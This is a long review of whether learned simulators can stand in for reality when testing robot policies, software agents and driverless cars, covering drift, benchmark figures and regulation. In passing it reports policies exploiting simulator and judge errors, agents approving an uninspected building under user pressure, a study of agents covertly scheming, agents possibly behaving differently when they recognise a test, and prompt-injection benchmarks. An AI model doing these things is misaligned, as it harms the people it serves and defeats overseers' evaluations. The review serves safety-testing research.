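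Smolyanskiy and Shock saved the simulator 100 times during training and let the planner fly 20 landings with each version. A score above 200 counts as a perfect landing. In one training run, the smoothed average score peaked at 153 around epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while the simulator's error on held-out recordings kept falling. Of eight runs that differed only in their random seed, five collapsed. One seed collapsed from a peak of 99 to −32 on one model of graphics card but ended at 158 on another. In a comparison of five runs, the one with the highest held-out error late in training had the best final score, 189.

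They then looked for a statistic of the simulator and the recordings that would predict a collapse. None of the 108 they tried did better than chance once they corrected for the number of attempts. The most promising had a rank correlation with the outcome of 0.82 in absolute value on the original runs, but its correlations on 12 new runs were −0.17 and −0.09. Earlier versions of their paper claimed that one such statistic could select good simulators without test flights, but the current version withdraws that claim.

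There is little evidence that exploitation caused the collapses, though it would be a natural explanation. In nine runs, the planner's imagined flights were as close to the training data late in training as early on. Measures of how much the planner overestimated its score did not distinguish collapsing runs from healthy ones. These checks are incomplete, since the one on imagined flights stopped before the craft's legs touched the ground and so did not cover the landing.

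The simulators also underestimated the penalty for crashing, which matters more for safety tests because it happened in healthy runs too. Starting 25 steps before a recorded crash and following the same actions, they predicted a loss of only seven to ten points, when the actual penalty is 100. The planner could still land well by following the small rewards for slow, upright flight. But a tester who used the simulated score to look for crashes would have missed most of the penalty.

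LunarLander is a small game, and none of the same eight seeds collapsed in Reacher, a second control task. Smolyanskiy and Shock suggest that the reward explains the difference. In Reacher, the current observation and action almost completely determine the reward, whereas much of the score in LunarLander depends on rare events at the end. Tests for rare harm resemble LunarLander in this respect.

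### Ranking policies in video simulators

The evidence from video simulators is more favourable. In these studies the policies came from elsewhere, and the question was whether the simulator would rate them as reality or a physics engine does. Two numbers summarise the answer. The *mean gap* is the average distance between simulated and reference success rates, in percentage points. The other number is the rank correlation between the two orders. If $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s two ranks, then for $n$ policies without ties it is

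$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

A simulator can do well on rank correlation and badly on mean gap, or the reverse. A simulator that rates every policy 20 points too low has a perfect rank correlation but a mean gap of 20 points. If the real rates all lie between 88% and 92%, a simulator that always predicts 90% has a mean gap of at most two points but can't rank the policies.

PrimeSim and InertialWorld are action-conditioned video models. WorldGym is an earlier model of the same kind and was evaluated on the same test as InertialWorld.

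| Simulator | Policies | Reference | Who judged simulated success | Order | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo, from the Gemini Robotics Team | 8 | Real robots | People | Correct | Rates too low |
| PrimeSim | 8 | A physics simulator | An image classifier | Correct | 2.8 |
| InertialWorld | 4 | Published results from real robots | Apparently volunteers | Correct | 15.1 |
| WorldGym | 4 | Published results from real robots | Apparently volunteers | | 20.6 |

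Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) report the best figures in *PrimeSim*. They ran eight versions of a robot-arm policy from the same 300 starting positions, once in PrimeSim and once in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator. Success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. PrimeSim ranked all eight versions in the same order as LIBERO, and its success rates were all within 7.0 percentage points of LIBERO's. If the runs had been independent, chance alone would have produced a mean gap of about three points, so this agreement is about as close as 300 runs can show.

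However, this match is between two simulators, PrimeSim and LIBERO. Davies and colleagues report no test of PrimeSim's verdicts on a physical robot, which they call the most important gap in their evidence. The totals could also match even if individual runs don't, because a policy could succeed in PrimeSim from some starting positions where it fails in LIBERO, and vice versa.

A second video model in the same study had a rank correlation of 0.90 even though it misordered several policies. With eight policies, swapping four neighbouring pairs would put every policy at the wrong rank and still give a correlation of 0.90. The model also underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, and these matter most to a developer choosing which version to release.

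### Why very different policies are an easy test

A simulator doesn't need to be good to separate a policy that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time. Ten runs of each in a perfect simulator give the right order about 95% of the time, and a fairly bad simulator would need only a few more runs to match that. Policies of similar skill are much harder to rank. PrimeSim's two best policies succeeded in 82% and 85% of LIBERO runs. If those were their true rates, a perfect simulator with 300 new runs of each would put them in the wrong order about one time in six.

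Safety comparisons are even harder. Suppose one policy causes harm once in 1,000 runs and another once in 10,000. If each is run 300 times in a perfect simulator, there is a 72% chance that neither causes any harm, in which case the results don't distinguish the two policies.

In *Inertial Video World Models*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of RT-1, a robot policy from Google. The versions differed widely in skill and included one from the beginning of training and one from the end. Each tried to open and close drawers in InertialWorld for up to 113 steps, seeing only the generated images. The simulated success rates put the four versions in the right order, with 13.9% for the earliest version and 55.6%, 58.3% and 69.4% for the others.

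Each percentage comes from 36 runs, so 55.6% and 58.3% differ by a single success. Four policies would also fall into the right order by luck one time in 24. The small samples also make the mean gap of 15.1 points hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues calculated it separately for each task, with 18 runs per policy, and at success rates near 50% even a perfect simulator would show a gap of about nine points by chance. They used published averages from real robots as their reference, so they couldn't compare individual runs.

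The study allows a direct comparison of accuracy with verdicts because it tested the same five video models for both. In the next table, the frame error is the mean squared difference from the real video over 32 frames, multiplied by 1,000. The motion error compares how far pixels move in the generated and real videos, and the table shows how much each model's motion error exceeds InertialWorld's.

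| Simulator | Frame error | Additional motion error (pixels) | Mean gap in success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| InertialWorld | 5.1 | 0 | 15.1 |
| RLVR-World | 8.6 | 0.08 | 31.7 |
| WorldGym | 9.4 | 0.52 | 20.6 |
| Vid2World | 10.1 | 0.30 | 29.0 |
| DriftWorld | 11.6 | 0.33 | 42.1 |

The most accurate model had the smallest gap in success rates, and the model with the largest frame error had the largest gap. The other three models did not follow this pattern. WorldGym, for example, had the worst motion error but the second-smallest gap. The rank correlation with the gap is 0.7 for frame error and 0.3 for motion error, but five models are too few to distinguish either correlation from chance. RLVR-World's frame error is also misleadingly low because nearly all the test videos were in its training data.

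### When a program marks the runs

An accurate simulation still gives the wrong verdict if its outcome is scored incorrectly. In PrimeSim, an image classifier checks every generated frame, and a run counts as a success if the classifier accepts any one of them, so the chance of a false pass grows with the number of frames. If the classifier wrongly accepted one frame in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent, a failed run of 200 frames would have an 18% chance of passing. Mistakes on neighbouring frames tend to coincide, which lowers that figure, and the close match with LIBERO suggests that few false passes occurred or that missed successes offset them.

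A moderately unreliable judge distorts ordinary success rates only slightly. Suppose it passes 95% of successes and 5% of failures. A true success rate $p$ then appears as $0.05+0.9p$, so 30% becomes 32% and 85% becomes 81.5%. The ranking of policies stays the same as long as the judge's error rates are the same for every policy.

The same kind of judge is nearly useless when harm is rare. If it catches 95% of harmful runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, it will flag 1.09% of runs from a policy that causes harm once in 1,000 runs, and 1.01% of runs from a policy that is ten times safer. More than nine in ten of the alarms for the first policy are false. Human review of every alarm would remove the false ones, but it wouldn't recover the harmful runs that the judge missed.

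A policy can also learn to exploit the classifier that judges its success. Davies and colleagues trained a policy inside PrimeSim for 200 steps, using the classifier's verdict as the only reward. Its success rate rose from 60.1% to 71.9% in PrimeSim and from 61.7% to 73.2% in LIBERO. The two gains are almost equal, so the policy did not noticeably exploit either PrimeSim or the classifier. However, it could already do the task before this deliberately short training, whereas Singh's policies started from scratch and had much more opportunity to find errors.

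### The L0 to L7 ladder

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers test simulators and finds a recurring mismatch between claims and evidence. For instance, researchers show that a model makes convincing video, then present it as a tool for choosing or training policies. Researchers in model-based control had identified the underlying problem years earlier and called it *objective mismatch*, meaning that the error a simulator learns to reduce differs from what its user needs.

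They organise the kinds of evidence on a ladder from L0 (visual plausibility) to L7 (usefulness for improving policies). The levels measure different properties, so a simulator can do well on a high level and badly on a lower one. PrimeSim ranked its eight policies correctly, but on a benchmark of simulator behaviour it scored only 37.1 for how objects respond to being pushed, turned or dropped, which was still the best score among the six models tested.

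Yu and colleagues ask for several kinds of evidence beyond realistic video. One is *interventional* accuracy, or how well the simulator predicts what would follow from actions other than the recorded ones. In most recordings of a robot arm pulling a drawer, the gripper is holding the handle. A simulator trained on them can learn that pulling opens drawers, and then show a drawer opening even when the gripper has missed the handle. To check for this error, a tester has to return the real robot to the same starting point and try different actions, and such recordings are scarce.

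The evidence also has to cover closed-loop runs at full length, agreement on the ranking of policies, and calibrated uncertainty. For a simulator that will train policies, Yu and colleagues add two measurements. *Optimisation lift* is how much that training improves policies in the real environment, and the *exploitability gap* is how much policies gain from the simulator's errors. PrimeSim's training result is an example of optimisation lift, with LIBERO used in place of the real environment. Singh's rebuilt simulators show how large the exploitability gap can be. Yu and colleagues find that recent papers on video simulators rarely report exploitability.

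They want developers to state in advance which policies, outcomes and decisions a simulator is for. They say a simulator that only evaluates finished policies mainly needs correct rankings and calibrated scores. Safety testing often starts this way and then becomes more demanding. If a developer changes a policy after each simulated failure and repeats the test until it passes, the simulator has become part of training, and the developer also needs evidence that the policy did not pass by exploiting the simulator's errors.

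## Can a language model stand in for the software world in which agents are tested?

A software agent reads email, edits files and updates databases by calling tools. To avoid risking real accounts, a tester can have a language model write the tools' replies. The simulated world consists entirely of text, and a deleted file stays deleted only if every later reply is consistent with the deletion.

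### The transcript as the only record

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two language models that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on more than ten million recorded interactions to imitate seven kinds of environment, including a Linux terminal, a search engine and an Android phone.

Each step of a test works like this:

1. The agent issues a tool call, such as a command to list a folder.
2. The simulator receives the opening prompt, all earlier calls and replies, and the new call.
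3. It writes the reply it predicts the real tool would give.
4. The call and the reply join the transcript, which both the agent and the simulator read at the next step.

The opening prompt describes the starting state, such as the installed software and the free disk space. It can also specify events. In one of the Qwen team's examples, the prompt specifies that a software package downloads normally and then fails to install because the disk is full. A safety tester could specify a rare hazard in the same way, without building anything.

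A real terminal stores the result of every command on a disk. In the basic simulated terminal, the model has only a description of the starting disk and a list of everything that has happened since, so it has to work out the current state again at every step.

### A deleted file comes back

Suppose a tester puts an agent in a simulated company folder that contains the file payroll.csv. The agent lists the folder at step 1 and deletes the file at step 3, and the simulator confirms the deletion. The agent then works on other files until step 40, when it lists the folder again. The transcript contains the old listing, which includes payroll.csv, and one short exchange, 37 steps back, that records the deletion. If the simulator fails to account for that exchange, the file reappears in the new listing.

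The effect on the verdict depends on the task. If the user asked the agent to delete the file and then share the folder with a contractor, the agent did the right thing, but the simulated contractor still receives the payroll and the judge records a leak. If nobody asked for the deletion and this was the only copy, the agent destroyed company data, but a judge who checks the folder at the end will find nothing missing and pass the agent.

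Numerical error usually builds up more gradually. A simulated joint angle might be off by a tenth of a degree at step 3 and by two degrees at step 40. A tester can plot the increase and stop the run at a chosen tolerance. But the simulated folder is exactly right for 39 steps, and then its listing contradicts the record about whether a file exists. That contradiction becomes part of the record too. After step 40, the latest listing includes payroll.csv, which makes the simulator more likely to keep it there. If the agent opens the file, the rest of the run may depend on something that could not have happened.

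The chance $p$ that a step introduces a contradiction that matters is a more useful measure of this kind of failure than a growth rate. If that chance is the same at every step and independent of earlier steps, a run of $H$ steps stays free of such contradictions with probability $(1-p)^H$. With $p$ at 1%, that is 67% for 40 steps and 37% for 100. The probability may be lower in real runs, because a longer transcript contains more changes to keep track of. But many contradictions are harmless, such as a wrong size for a file that the agent never uses.

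### How often is a single reply right?

*EnvSimBench* tests language models on single steps and counts a simulation as faithful only if the tool's reply and the state of the environment after the call both exactly match the real ones. The correct answers come from running the tool's code. Each test gives the model the current state and the tool's code, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct anything from a transcript.

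Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took 400 of these tests. They got the state right at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23% of the time when it changed something. Turning on reasoning mode raised that range to 19 to 25%.

A second set has 100 tests for each number of changes. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the seven models.

| Changes to the state | Reply exactly right | State exactly right |
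|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57–69% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 27–95% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 33–93% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–100% | 0–30% |
| 5 | 27–87% | 1–6% |
| 7 | 11–89% | 6–24% |
| 12 | 23–56% | 0–10% |

Even a model with the best score for a single change, 81%, would get ten such changes in a row right only 12% of the time if its errors were independent. The partial recovery at seven changes probably comes from repetitive calls, such as one that blocks seven consecutive dates in a booking calendar.

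Exact matching makes the models look worse than they are for safety testing. Among failures with three or more changes, 23 to 28% involved a value such as a timestamp, which a model can't determine without running the code. In one case, a model updated four of five fields correctly and failed because its value for the fifth, a time, was 34 seconds off. Some reply scores are low because a model returned the right message without the structure around it.

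That doesn't excuse most of the failures. When a call should have created a new record, the models left it out in 68 to 79% of the failures with three or more changes. In one test, the missing record was a log entry for returned equipment. A safety judge may rely on such entries to find out what an agent did.

The agent often has no way to notice these failures. For four of the seven models, at least half of the failures with three or more changes came with an entirely correct reply. (The paper's text gives 50 to 64%, and its detailed breakdown gives mostly higher figures.) For example, an agent might receive confirmation that it has returned the equipment while the simulated inventory still lists it as on loan.

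Models also invent rules. In one test, four models rejected three valid wildlife sightings. One marked the sightings as duplicates recorded within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. The other three marked ordinary latitudes as invalid. If a simulator invented a rule that blocked an agent's harmful call, the agent's environment would look safer than it is.

The benchmark doesn't measure how often a file deleted at step 3 reappears at step 40, because every test starts from the correct state. A simulator that has only the transcript must infer that state, which adds another source of error.

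### From single replies to whole runs

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that gives accurate individual replies also produces accurate whole runs. They used text environments, including household tasks (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (SciWorld), puzzles (TextWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). They fine-tuned two small open models on recorded GPT-4o runs, with 40,000 for each of the first three environments and 70,000 for the shop.

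Fine-tuning made a large difference. With three examples in the prompt, the best general-purpose model predicted the household's exact next state 77% of the time. The fine-tuned models did so more than 99% of the time.

Li and colleagues then let seven agents act inside each simulator and replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. Their *consistency ratio* is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' success rate when they act directly in the real environment. The table shows the results for one of the two simulators, with success rates averaged over the seven agents.

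| Environment | Next state exactly right | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulator | Success when replayed | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

The other simulator's ratios were 0.98, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.76. Consistency is high in TextWorld even though nearly 30% of predictions fail the exact-match test, partly because different wordings can describe the same state.

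As with PrimeSim's success rates, matching totals don't show that individual runs are right. When GPT-4o-mini played TextWorld in the simulator, it succeeded every time. It also succeeded 97% of the time in the real environment, so the simulated rate was almost correct. But only 69% of the action sequences that succeeded in the simulator also worked when replayed. The other 31% of the transcripts recorded a success that those actions would not have produced. A tester who reads transcripts for unsafe acts needs the individual runs to be right. (Replay is a harsh test, since an agent that saw the real replies might have changed course.)

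The shop simulator, by contrast, ranked its seven agents almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but underestimated every agent's success rate, by an average of eight percentage points. As with the video simulators, the ranking was an easy test because the agents' real success rates varied widely, from 6% to 61%.

The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* reports that consistency in the shop rose to nearly 100% when the researchers began simulated runs with real observations. This held even for the GPT-4o agent, whose consistency ratio had been 0.56 in one simulator and 0.77 in the other. Real observations probably helped because a model can't predict which products a shop sells but can keep using a list of real ones.

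All these results concern success at ordinary tasks. They don't show whether a simulator preserves the rate of unsafe acts.

### Do more realistic tests find more unsafe acts?

In the best-known check of safety verdicts, from 2024, reviewers confirmed about two-thirds of the failures that ToolEmu had flagged. The unconfirmed 31.2% is the share of flagged failures that were false. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a 2026 review, calls it a false positive rate, but that would be the share of safe runs flagged as failures, which could be much lower or higher. The safest agent failed 23.9% of the time across ToolEmu's 144 test cases. The agents and the simulator are now several generations old.

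The review classes only one of its 40 benchmarks, ToolEmu, as having a language model write the tools' replies. It concludes that more realistic benchmarks consistently report higher rates of unsafe behaviour. Its main example compares ToolEmu's 23.9% with OpenAgentSafety, where agents use a real shell, browser and messaging tools inside isolated containers. Those agents behaved unsafely in 50 to 86% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to do so.

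This comparison can't show that realism caused the difference, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and agents. ToolEmu's figure is for its safest agent, while OpenAgentSafety's is a range that counts only tasks where safety was at stake.

The review also contains a better comparison, which tested the same 12 models on four benchmarks. The medians below are calculated from its results. One model did not complete AgentHarm.

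| Benchmark | Environment | Source of the danger | Median unsafe rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Sandbox | A user asks for something harmful | 10% | 4–74% |
| InjecAgent | Sandbox | Tool output contains malicious instructions | 0% | 0–42% |
| AgentDojo | Container | Tool output contains malicious instructions | about 90% | 40–100% |
| ODCV-Bench | Container | Performance targets reward breaking rules | 34% | 12–67% |

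In the review's classification, containers are more realistic than sandboxes, and both container benchmarks have higher medians. InjecAgent and AgentDojo are the closest to a fair comparison because they test the same models against the same kind of danger. But they differ in their attacks, tools and tasks, any of which could explain the gap. The pattern also fails for some models. Grok 4.20 behaved unsafely in 74% of AgentHarm's tests but only 40% of AgentDojo's. The four benchmarks' rankings of the models were no more similar than random orderings, so the benchmarks probably measure different things. None of the four uses a language model to write the tools' replies.

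Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) provide a counterexample in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*. They tested 12 agents on 1,072 scenarios with simulated tools. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of episodes, and several did so in more than 70%. In these scenarios, a second language model plays a user who pushes the agent towards the unsafe act. In one, a building has passed every inspection according to a summary, but the source records show that it still needs a fire-safety reinspection. The simulated user presses the agent to approve the building anyway, and the agent does so by the third turn. Pressure on the agent can evidently matter as much as the realism of the tools.

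To isolate the effect of realism, a tester would have to give the same agents the same tasks, use the same judge, and change only the source of the tools' replies. Li and colleagues did roughly this for task success and found that, in WebShop, agents succeeded less often in the simulator than in the real environment. If a simulator's mistakes also made harmful tasks harder to finish, tests in it would undercount unsafe acts. The review borrows the phrase "security by incompetence" for agents that seem safe because they can't carry out the harmful task. This effect makes the review's conclusion plausible but doesn't establish it, since a simulator can also create unsafe acts, as in the leaked payroll.

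The most useful check would be to compare the results of simulated audits with what agents do after release. According to the review, no benchmark has compared its results with records of incidents in real deployments, so it is still unknown how well a simulated audit predicts how an agent will behave once released.

### If the agent can tell

A test in an accurate simulator could still produce the wrong verdict if the agent worked out that its environment was simulated. The agent might take more care than usual because it expected to be graded, which could lead to a false pass. It might also fail a test it would have passed in real use, because it concluded that deleting an imaginary file harms nobody. The tester can't tell from the verdict alone whether the agent behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

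Using a language model as the simulator introduces its own clues that the environment is not real. Drift that corrupts the simulated state can also alert the agent, because a deleted file that returns is a sign that no real disk exists. Tool names can also look artificial. In the building scenario, the tool that approves the building is called "apply_context_based_state_update", an unlikely name in real permit software. A long test gives the agent more chances to notice such clues.

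The 2026 evidence on this is indirect. Jia and colleagues ran every scenario with two versions of the instructions. One told the agent it was trusted to operate independently within normal limits, and the other warned that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour in most risk categories. The review also describes a 2026 study of *scheming*, where an agent covertly pursues aims its overseers would not accept. Removing a single tool reduced the scheming rate from 59% to 3%, while increased oversight sometimes raised it by up to 25%.

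Both results show that small changes in a test can change an agent's behaviour a lot. They don't show that the agents recognised a simulation, because a warning or a missing tool could affect even an agent that believed everything was real. A direct test would vary how real the environment seems while keeping the instructions, the tools and the opportunity for harm the same.

### Keeping the state outside the model

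One remedy is to have programs produce the replies instead of the model. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCP-Persona* for applications such as Slack, Instagram and the office suite Lark. They sent each real tool many valid and invalid calls and recorded its responses. A language model then wrote a Python program that imitated the tool, along with code to store the data. During a test, the program produces the tool's replies without the language model. A calendar event that the program removes from the stored data stays removed.

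Wang and colleagues compared the programs for Lark's 14 tools with 50 recorded calls to the real tools, half successful and half failed. Before each call, they restored the state that the real tool had started from.

| Simulated tools | Valid calls accepted | Invalid calls rejected | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from documentation only | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |
| Programs built from recorded calls | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |

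The documentation-only version often rejected valid calls because it applied rules that didn't exist, as did the models that rejected the wildlife sightings. The comparison mainly shows the value of recorded calls, and doesn't establish how much using programs instead of a model helps. With 50 calls, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 98%. Agreement means only that both tools accepted or both rejected the call, and the text of their responses was similar but not identical. Because Wang and colleagues restored the state each time, they did not measure whether errors build up over a long run.

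Programs require access to the real tool, and they may be wrong about calls that nobody recorded. They are also poorly suited to open-ended content, such as a colleague's answer to an email.

A second remedy keeps the language model but gives it an explicit *state store*, a database outside the transcript. At each step, the model reads the current state and proposes changes, and a program applies them. EnvSimBench uses this format for its single-step tests. In the payroll example, the file would be gone from the database after step 3, so the state the model reads at step 40 would not include it.

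A state store keeps the model's mistakes as well as its correct changes. If the model fails to record the deletion at step 3, the file remains in the database for the rest of the run. EnvSimBench's results suggest that this would happen often when a call makes several changes. The paper also describes a small model trained for the task, which got the state right in 45.3% of all 400 tests, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven general-purpose models. For calls with five changes, it was still right only 2% of the time.

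Jia and colleagues' tool environment also tracks its state during each episode. But their main test lasted at most four turns, and they extended it to ten turns for only 180 scenarios, so their results provide little evidence about drift over 40 steps.

The third remedy is to restart from real transcripts. The tester takes a recording of an agent using real tools, cuts it at an interesting moment, and lets the simulator continue from there. The history then contains no simulated errors, and the simulator has fewer steps to generate. The improvement in WebShop suggests that this can help considerably when the environment contains facts that a model can't guess. Starting from a real transcript also removes some of the clues that the setting is artificial.

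But the transcript may omit facts that the agent never looked up, and drift can begin again with the first simulated reply. A tester also can't restart in the middle of a harmful act unless a real agent has already begun one. If no agent has carried out a 40-step sequence, the simulator still has to produce all 40 replies to test it.

A simulator can combine these remedies. Programs could handle files, payments and permissions, where a single contradiction can reverse a verdict, while a language model writes emails and search results. The simulation could start from a real transcript. The judge should read the stored state as well as the transcript, because a reply can confirm a deletion that never happened. To measure how long the simulator stays consistent, a tester could replay long recordings of real tool calls and note the first step at which the stored state differs from the recording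 in a way that would change the verdict.

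## What evidence makes simulated driving count towards a safety case?

Developers of driverless cars already rely on simulated driving to argue that a car is safe, and regulators have written rules for when such evidence counts. Regulators wrote those rules mainly for physics-based tools, but developers have begun to use learned simulators too.

### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Waymo trained the model further to generate camera images and the output of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. In a simulated drive, the car's software receives this output instead of real sensor data. Waymo says its software had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads without a human driver and billions of miles in virtual worlds, but it doesn't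 say how many of the virtual miles used the new model.

Engineers can control a scene by changing the car's own driving, for example to replay a recorded trip along a different route, or by rearranging the roads, traffic signals and other road users. They can also describe a change in words, such as a different time of day or an entirely invented scene with a tornado or an elephant. The model converts ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have collected in the same place.

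Waymo says longer simulations take more computation and are harder to keep stable. It runs them on a more efficient variant of the model, which it says needs much less computation while keeping the scenes realistic. The examples include a drive through a busy neighbourhood and a U-turn by an SUV. In the announcement, Waymo doesn't report how long these scenes last in simulated time, or give any measure of how their accuracy changes as they run.

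The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that Waymo had published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement. Waymo's videos show plausible-looking scenes, but an outsider can't tell from them how far into a simulation the model can be trusted.

### Where simulation enters a safety case

The law firm Sidley's article *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Suppose a company claims that its robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk in one city. A supporting claim might be that the car avoids oncoming vehicles in its lane. The company could support this claim with test-track runs, any real encounters on the road, and 10,000 simulated encounters at different speeds and in different weather.

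The simulated runs count only if the simulator is accurate enough for wrong-way encounters. That is a further claim, and it needs evidence from outside the simulator. (The Stanford brief's proposal to oversee the learned environment itself amounts to examining this claim separately.)

Wang and colleagues add that a simulated evaluation's value depends on whether the simulator is sufficiently independent of the system it tests. If a company's fleet never recorded an unlit trailer at night, the car may fail to recognise one and the simulator may never generate one, so no simulated test would reveal the problem. Genie 3's training on a wide range of other videos may make such shared gaps less likely.

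### Simulated sensors

Generated sensor data has to affect the driving software as real data would, and looking real to a person is not enough. A developer can check this by regenerating the camera and lidar data for a recorded drive and running the same software on both versions. The software should detect the same objects at the same moments. If it detected simulated pedestrians 0.3 seconds sooner than real ones, a simulated car travelling at 50 km/h would have an extra 4.2 metres to stop, and could pass a test in which a real car would hit the pedestrian.

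The rarest scenes are the hardest to check against real recordings. Waymo says it transfers knowledge from two-dimensional video into lidar output. For example, there are many videos of elephants, but checking the simulated lidar of an elephant would require a real lidar recording of one.

Physics-based tools can be checked one part at a time. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London describes how rFpro, which sells such tools, compared its lighting, fog and clouds with theory, and its camera model with both theory and experiments. The company documents the range of conditions in which each part is valid. London works for rFpro, so this is a vendor's account, but it shows how separate models of fog and cameras can be tested individually. A network that generates the final image directly may have no separate fog model to test.

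### Simulated road users

The simplest simulated traffic replays a recording, so a cyclist keeps riding even if the car under test stops in front of her. A test of new driving software usually needs road users who react to the car.

Waymo's public Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023, scores simulated road users. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. For features such as speed, acceleration, distance to other objects, collisions and leaving the road, the score measures how probable the recorded value is, based on the 32 simulated values. Unlike squared error, this doesn't reward simulators for removing variation, because it scores a distribution.

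A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 111 metres in eight seconds. Eight seconds is long enough for another car to cut in, but often too short for two drivers to settle who goes first in a narrow street, which Waymo gives as an example of a scene that takes longer.

The score also provides little information about collisions. If one real eight-second scene in 100,000 contains a collision, even a perfect simulator that generates 32 versions of each scene would produce at least one collision for only about one scene in 3,000. Its score would be almost the same as that of a simulator in which nobody ever crashes.

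A recording shows only how people reacted to what the recorded car did. Waymo suggests using its model to find out whether its car could safely have driven more confidently in a situation where it yielded. The answer depends largely on whether the other driver would have given way, and the recording can't show that. If simulated drivers give way more readily than real ones, more assertive software will look safer than it is.

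### Simulated crash rates

Accurate sensors and road users don't by themselves give the right crash rate, because engineers choose which scenes to simulate. If scenes of type $i$ occur $f_i$ times per million miles and end in a crash with probability $p_i$, the number of crashes per million miles is

$$R=\sum_i f_i\,p_i .$$

A simulator can estimate $p_i$, but the frequencies $f_i$ have to come from real roads.

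Suppose other cars cut in sharply 20,000 times per million miles, and one in a million of these cut-ins ends in a crash. Cut-ins then contribute 0.02 crashes per million miles. If an elephant appeared once every 100 million miles and the car hit it half the time, elephants would contribute 0.005. A simulator that missed half of the cut-in crashes would underestimate the total crash rate by more than one that left out elephants.

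Waymo has driven enough real miles to check simulated rates of common, minor collisions. But an event that happens once per 100 million miles would have occurred only about twice, too few times to confirm a simulated rate. The software has also changed over those miles, so older crashes may be weak evidence about the current version. Waymo's announcement doesn't compare simulated crash or near-miss rates with real ones.

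The developer also needs to know what rate is acceptable. The draft UN rules require a car to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and developers of driverless cars in the United States, argues that the draft gives no objective way to measure this.

### What regulators require

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules require manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world driving, and to show that their virtual tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

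The package has two parts, a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation on vehicle approval. The UN Regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object. They have six months to do so under a formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). UN News had expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month.

At a meeting, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts depend more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. London's account of the technical regulation, written before the June vote, lists what manufacturers must document about a *simulation toolchain*, the set of programs that together produce a simulated drive. They must state its range of use, limitations, assumptions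 and sources of uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment, proposed on 10 June, that would add a separate paragraph on documenting each toolchain's scope and limitations. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises wording proposed for the guidance that will accompany the rules, which was still in draft in the spring. Under that wording, an assessor may use virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims, but the tests should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.

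London reports that the draft sets no minimum level of fidelity or accuracy, and requires only that quality be proportionate to the risk. The Alliance complains that the simulation requirements are too detailed in covering the qualifications of individual staff, and too vague in giving no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation.

Under the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 (available on EUR-Lex), a manufacturer can't obtain approval on the basis of simulation alone. The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, including a lane-keeping test that lasts at least five minutes, almost 40 times as long as a scene in the Sim Agents Challenge. These details come from the original 2022 text, and a consolidated version dates from March 2026.

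The credibility assessment must define an "envelope" within which the virtual tool can support the safety assessment. The manufacturer chooses which measures to use when comparing simulation with reality, such as how often the software detects an object, where the car is at each moment, or when it starts to brake. It must justify its tolerance for differences between the two and show that the tool stays within it. It must also measure the uncertainty in the results and add safety margins where necessary. The authority reviews the documents and may run physical tests of the complete tool, but the regulation doesn't require those tests.

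### Do these rules fit a generative model?

Many of the EU requirements, such as the stated tolerance and the comparison with reality, can apply to any simulator. Others depend on features that a generative model may lack.

| EU requirement | Physics-based simulator | Generative simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate numerical errors and keep them small | Shorten the time step and check that the result settles | Rounding errors are measurable, but there may be no equation whose exact solution the result should approach |
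| Test sensitivity to the most important parameters | Change the friction coefficient | A prompt for "light snow" contains no friction coefficient |
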